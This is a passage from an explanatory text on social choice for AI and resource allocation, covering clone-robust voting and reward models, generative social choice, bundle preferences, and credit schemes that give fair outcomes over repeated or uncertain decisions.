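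Real users rarely all agree on which options are similar. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) proves that no rule that picks the majority's choice when there are only two options can fully extend this protection to near-clones. Suppose 50 users rank the options A, B, C, another 50 rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them A, C, B. Everyone ranks B next to C, so those two are clones. All but one rank A next to B, so those two are near-clones. If A wins, removing A should make B win, but C beats B by 51 to 50. If B or C wins, removing the winner should make the other win, but A beats each of them by 51 to 50.

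The rules that handle exact clones still do better in practice. Delemazure examined 2,581 votes from the Habermas Machine data, each with five people ranking four statements. In 36.5 per cent of the votes, all five people ranked some pair of statements next to each other, compared with about 17 per cent for random rankings. When four of the five people ranked a pair together, instant-runoff voting passed the test 85 per cent of the time, Ranked Pairs 83 per cent and Borda 71 per cent.

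### Copies in the training data

If a language model generates 50 schedules, 40 may be versions of the same one, whereas a person who drafts three by hand will probably make them different. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's outputs tend to cluster around a few answers, which reappear with different wording, order or length. The number of versions depends more on how the model generates text than on what people want.

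Copies affect reward models less directly than they affected the five teams. People comparing two near-copies will split about evenly, so a copy doesn't give its original an easy win, but it does add weight to every comparison with that kind of option. The table shows how often people prefer each of three plans to the others, counting a plan against itself as 50 per cent.

| Plan | Against P | Against Q | Against R | Average | Average after adding a copy of R |
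|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 65% | 50% | 55% | 54% |
| Q | 35% | 50% | 70% | 52% | 56% |
| R | 50% | 30% | 50% | 43% | 45% |

An unrestricted reward model ranks options by these averages, as the Borda rule does. P is ahead at first. Although nobody's preferences change, Q overtakes P when the copy of R is added, because Q does well against R and R now counts twice.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that standard reward learning has this weakness no matter how close the copy is to the original. The paper's remedy gives each option a weight and counts each comparison in proportion to the product of the two options' weights. If R and its copy split the weight R had alone, the averages for P and Q return to 55 and 52 per cent.

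To calculate the weights, Procaccia and colleagues represent each option as a point in a space and give it the share of the space closer to it than to any other option. For example, options at three corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the third option is added at (0.9, 1), the third option and its copy together get 0.42, while the first two options get 0.34 and 0.24. These changes shrink as the copy gets closer to the original. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a very close copy also barely changes the learned scores, provided that people's opinions vary gradually across the space and there are enough comparisons of every pair.

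Procaccia and colleagues also ran a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and stood in for three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard training, adding near-copies to the data changed the topic with the highest average score from romance to art, but the scores stayed roughly the same under the weighted method. The researchers designed this case to show the problem, and they note that it doesn't show how common the problem is.

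The remedy also depends on what counts as close. Halpern and colleagues note that developers have to choose how to represent options as points, how to measure distance and which space to divide up. A distance measure built for text could work badly for allocations. "Send the van to the north pantry" and "send the van to the south pantry" differ by one word but have opposite results for the people waiting for food. An allocation system would do better to compare who gets what, and when. Even then, a plan unlike all the others could get a large weight, because the region around it would be large.

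### Who writes the options

Removing copies doesn't help if a good option is missing from the list. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, warn that a language model that writes the candidates can gain the kind of agenda control that organisers have when they draw up a ballot. They illustrate their method with two people, one who favours solar power and one who favours nuclear, and give each statement a score for how well it fits each person's views.

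| We should… | Nuclear supporter | Solar supporter | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait before deciding | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| go nuclear | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| invest in clean energy, mainly solar | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| invest in a diverse portfolio of clean energy | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Maximin selects the diverse portfolio statement. If the model had not written it, maximin would have selected "go nuclear", and the solar supporter might not have known that a compromise was possible.

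Blair and Larson try to build fairness into how a statement is written. They represent each person with a language model prompted with that person's opinion. A search then builds the statement piece by piece, aiming to maximize the lowest score it gets from any of these models. By this measure, the search produced statements that were better for the worst-served person than those from the Habermas Machine and other methods. This approach makes the trade-off between people explicit, but it doesn't completely remove the agenda power, because another language model may still propose the pieces the search considers. The scores are also a rough stand-in for preferences. Each score is the product of the pieces' probabilities, so longer statements tend to score lower even if people would like them just as much.

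### Generative social choice

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write the options and an explicit rule to select among them. The goal is a short list of statements that represents the range of opinion in a group. The language model predicts how highly a given person would rate any statement, and it also writes statements that a large enough part of a group would rate highly.

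With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The procedure looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most, then repeats the process with the remaining 80.

If the model performs both tasks perfectly, the list satisfies *balanced justified representation*, which means that no 20 people all rate some statement at or above a given level while all rating their assigned statements below it. If 20 such people existed, all of them would still be unassigned when the procedure chose the statement for the first of them. It could have chosen the statement they all rated at or above that level, so it must have chosen one that everyone assigned to it rated at or above that level. The first person therefore could not have rated their assigned statement below it.

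The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, so a model that did its jobs perfectly would have no agenda power. Real models make mistakes, however. Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o, which was good at writing a statement for people with similar views but struggled to find such people, so they gave that task to a clustering algorithm. When two ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 87 per cent of the time.

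In a pilot, 100 US residents described their views on abortion, and the system wrote five statements from their answers. Another 100 residents rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 of them to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of these raters, 84 said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o wrote five statements from the same answers in a single step, the figure was 78.

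The simple method therefore did nearly as well, at least on a subject where the main positions are familiar. The researchers also checked whether either list had overlooked a group that the other list would have served better. The largest such group had 9 people for the single-step list and 5 for theirs, both well below the 20 needed to break the guarantee. This doesn't rule out a better statement that neither list contained. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants also vote on one another's statements, and that the organisers adopt the list only if none of those statements reveals an overlooked group.

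### Imperfect models and limited budgets

In a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) work out how much of the guarantee remains when the model makes mistakes. If its predicted ratings can be wrong by one level, and the statements it writes have at least half the support of the best possible ones, the method can still overlook a group. But it cannot overlook one that is at least twice the normal size and in which every member's assigned statement falls more than two levels short. They also prove that no method can do much better with a model that makes such errors.

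The follow-up also replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on their total length. With 80 people and 160 words, each person in effect controls two words, and a group of 20 can claim a 40-word statement. The researchers tested this on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Their system had a higher average score than each of four simpler methods on all four datasets, and 14 of the 16 differences were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

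GPT-4o calculated those scores using a different prompt from the system's, and nobody asked the reviewers or residents what they thought. Even by these scores, the system did not fully achieve proportional representation. Between 5 and 19 per cent of the alternative statements the researchers checked would have served some overlooked group better.

The mathematics carries over directly to participatory budgeting. A public project's cost in dollars replaces a statement's length in words, so 10 residents out of 100 can claim $50,000 of a $500,000 budget. Putting this into practice is harder, because, as Boehmer and colleagues note, the model would have to invent projects that people want and estimate their costs, which they considered beyond GPT-4o. Newer models are much more capable, but someone would still have to check that a proposed park can be built on the chosen site at the estimated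 cost.

Unlike many allocations, a list of statements can also include options that contradict each other. It can contain five conflicting opinions about abortion, but a computing cluster can't run five conflicting schedules at once. The guarantee therefore suits resources that can be split among groups, such as a budget. For a single shared outcome, a language model can still suggest compromises, but the system then needs a rule for choosing one, with all the difficulties of voting.

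### Items that belong together

Options also multiply when a decision has several parts. A group that chooses a starter, main course, dessert and wine, with six possibilities for each, has 1,296 possible menus. Ten items can form 1,024 bundles, counting the empty one, so few people could put a value on every one.

Deciding each part separately is much easier but can produce an outcome that most voters dislike. Lang's *Some representation and computational issues in social choice* gives the example of 100 voters deciding whether to build a swimming pool and whether to build a tennis court. 49 voters want only the pool, 49 want only the court and 2 want both. Each project wins its separate vote by 51 to 49, so the town builds both. This may be the worst outcome for 98 of the voters, for example because it raises their taxes too much.

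Adding up separate values causes a similar mistake when items are *complements*, meaning they are worth more together than apart. Suppose the system allocates a morning slot and an afternoon slot on one machine, and Training has a job that needs both.

| | Morning only | Afternoon only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Experiments | 30 | 30 | 60 |

A system that collects only a value for each slot gives both slots to Experiments, for a total of 60, although giving both to Training would be worth 100. If Training reported 50 for each slot, it would win both against Experiments. But if Service then reported 55 for the morning alone, Training would get only the afternoon, which is worth 10 to it. Training cannot express that it wants both slots or neither by reporting a separate value for each.

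*Substitutes* cause the opposite error. Suppose a pantry has freezer space for only one of two turkeys, so it values either one at 60 and both together at only 60. A second pantry values each turkey at 40. A system that adds up the separate values would send both turkeys to the first pantry, although splitting them would raise the total value from 60 to 100.

A system can ask about bundles without listing them all. It can ask users for a value for each item and a bonus or penalty for each pair, as in the course allocation system described earlier. For ten items, this takes at most 55 numbers instead of 1,023, but it can't express cases where three items are useful only together. Users can also name the few bundles they care about and give each a value. This suits Training, which needs only one line: "both slots, 100".

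Lang discusses languages for stating conditional preferences, such as "white wine if we have fish, red if we have meat". Such languages are close to how people talk, and language models could help translate ordinary requests into them. Deciding one part at a time is still risky, even when each user's preferences are described well. Lang shows that voting on the first part, and then on the second given that result, can produce a different winner from a single vote on the complete options.

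A system can also ask fewer questions by skipping those that can't change the result. In one of Lang's examples, eight people have ranked four options and a ninth has not. Under the Borda rule, A and C have 14 points each and B and D have 10. The ninth person can add at most 3 points to any option, so the system only has to ask whether they prefer A or C.

### The same losers every week

The rules so far mostly treat each decision as if it were the only one. Suppose the five teams choose a maintenance day every week. Three always want Monday and two always want Thursday. A majority vote treats every team equally each week, but after a year Monday has won all 52 votes.

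A rule can avoid this by keeping a running balance of credits for each team. Every team earns one credit a week. The day whose supporters have the most credits in total wins, and those supporters then give up five credits.

| Week | Monday group's credits | Thursday group's credits | Winner | Credits after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Monday | −2 and 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | Thursday | 1 and −1 |
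| 3 | 4 | 1 | Monday | −1 and 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | Thursday | 2 and −2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | Monday | 0 and 0 |

Monday wins three weeks in five and Thursday wins two, in proportion to the size of the groups. Each group's number of wins also stays within half a win of its proportional share. Before each choice, the groups have five credits between them, so the winning group has at least 2.5. It then loses five credits, which leaves it at most 2.5 below zero. The two balances now add up to zero, so the other group is at most 2.5 above. Since each win uses five credits, a balance of 2.5 equals half a win. After 52 weeks, Thursday has won 21 times.

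With more than two fixed groups, the possible gap is larger but still doesn't grow over time. The guarantee is weaker if alliances change from week to week. It also weights every week equally, so a team might use up its credits on routine weeks and have none left for the week of a product launch. Letting teams sit out weeks they don't care about would help, but a team whose favourite day is going to win anyway would then have a reason to pretend not to care and save its credits.

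When a decision happens only once, a lottery can provide the same proportions as chances. Blair and Larson look for a lottery in the *ex-ante core*. A group with two fifths of the users may replace the lottery with another, but its members then receive only two fifths of the new lottery's expected value. A lottery is in the core if no group can switch in this way and make at least one member better off without making any member worse off. Suppose winning is worth 1 to each team and losing is worth 0. Choosing Monday for certain is not in the core, because the Thursday teams, who are two fifths of the users, get nothing and could get 0.4 each by switching to Thursday for certain. Choosing Monday with probability 0.6 and Thursday with probability 0.4 is in the core. This lottery also maximises the product of the teams' expected values, and any lottery that does so is in the core.

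### Arrivals and departures

Accounts become harder to keep when users come and go. Suppose two pantries have each received 200 crates from a food bank when a third one joins. A rule that always serves whoever has received the least would send the next 200 crates to the newcomer. The food bank could instead start the newcomer's account at 200. That is reasonable if the pantry has only just opened, but the case for letting it catch up is much stronger if its clients have gone without food for a year. A user who leaves just before their turn also never gets what the others owed them.

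Resources also arrive one at a time, and food that is about to expire can't wait for the next delivery. Suppose some bread arrives today, which the first pantry values at 6 and the second at 5. If the system gives it to the first, tomorrow's delivery might be vegetables that the first values at 10 and the second at 1, and it would have been better to give the second pantry the bread and the first the vegetables. If the system gives the bread to the second, tomorrow's values might be reversed, and the first should have had the bread. Either choice can therefore turn out to be the wrong one. Keeping accounts lets the system compensate a pantry later, but can't recover the value lost.

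### Outcomes that are only predicted

A system usually has to choose before it knows the outcome. Suppose a food bank can either send four crates to each of two pantries or load ten crates onto one van that will reach only one of them, depending on which road is open. Each road is equally likely to be open.

| | Lowest expected number of crates | Expected number for the pantry that gets less |
|---|---|---|
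| Four crates each | 4 | 4 |
| One van | 5 | 0 |

Maximin ranks the van higher if we average over the possible outcomes before finding the worst-off pantry, as in the first column, but ranks the even split higher if we find the worst-off pantry in each outcome before averaging, as in the second. The product rule also depends on the order of these steps. The product of the expected numbers is 25 for the van and 16 for the split, while the expected product is 0 for the van and 16 for the split. The sum gives the same answer either way.

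As with drawing lots, averaging first makes sense when luck can even out over many deliveries, and looking at each outcome first makes more sense when one missed delivery means people go hungry. A designer who writes only "maximise the minimum" leaves this choice to whoever writes the code.

Prediction errors also don't always cancel out. If a scheduler consistently underestimates how long Training's jobs will take, it will keep giving Training too little time while its figures show equal treatment. The accounts should record what each user actually received, so that a shortfall this week counts in the user's favour next week.
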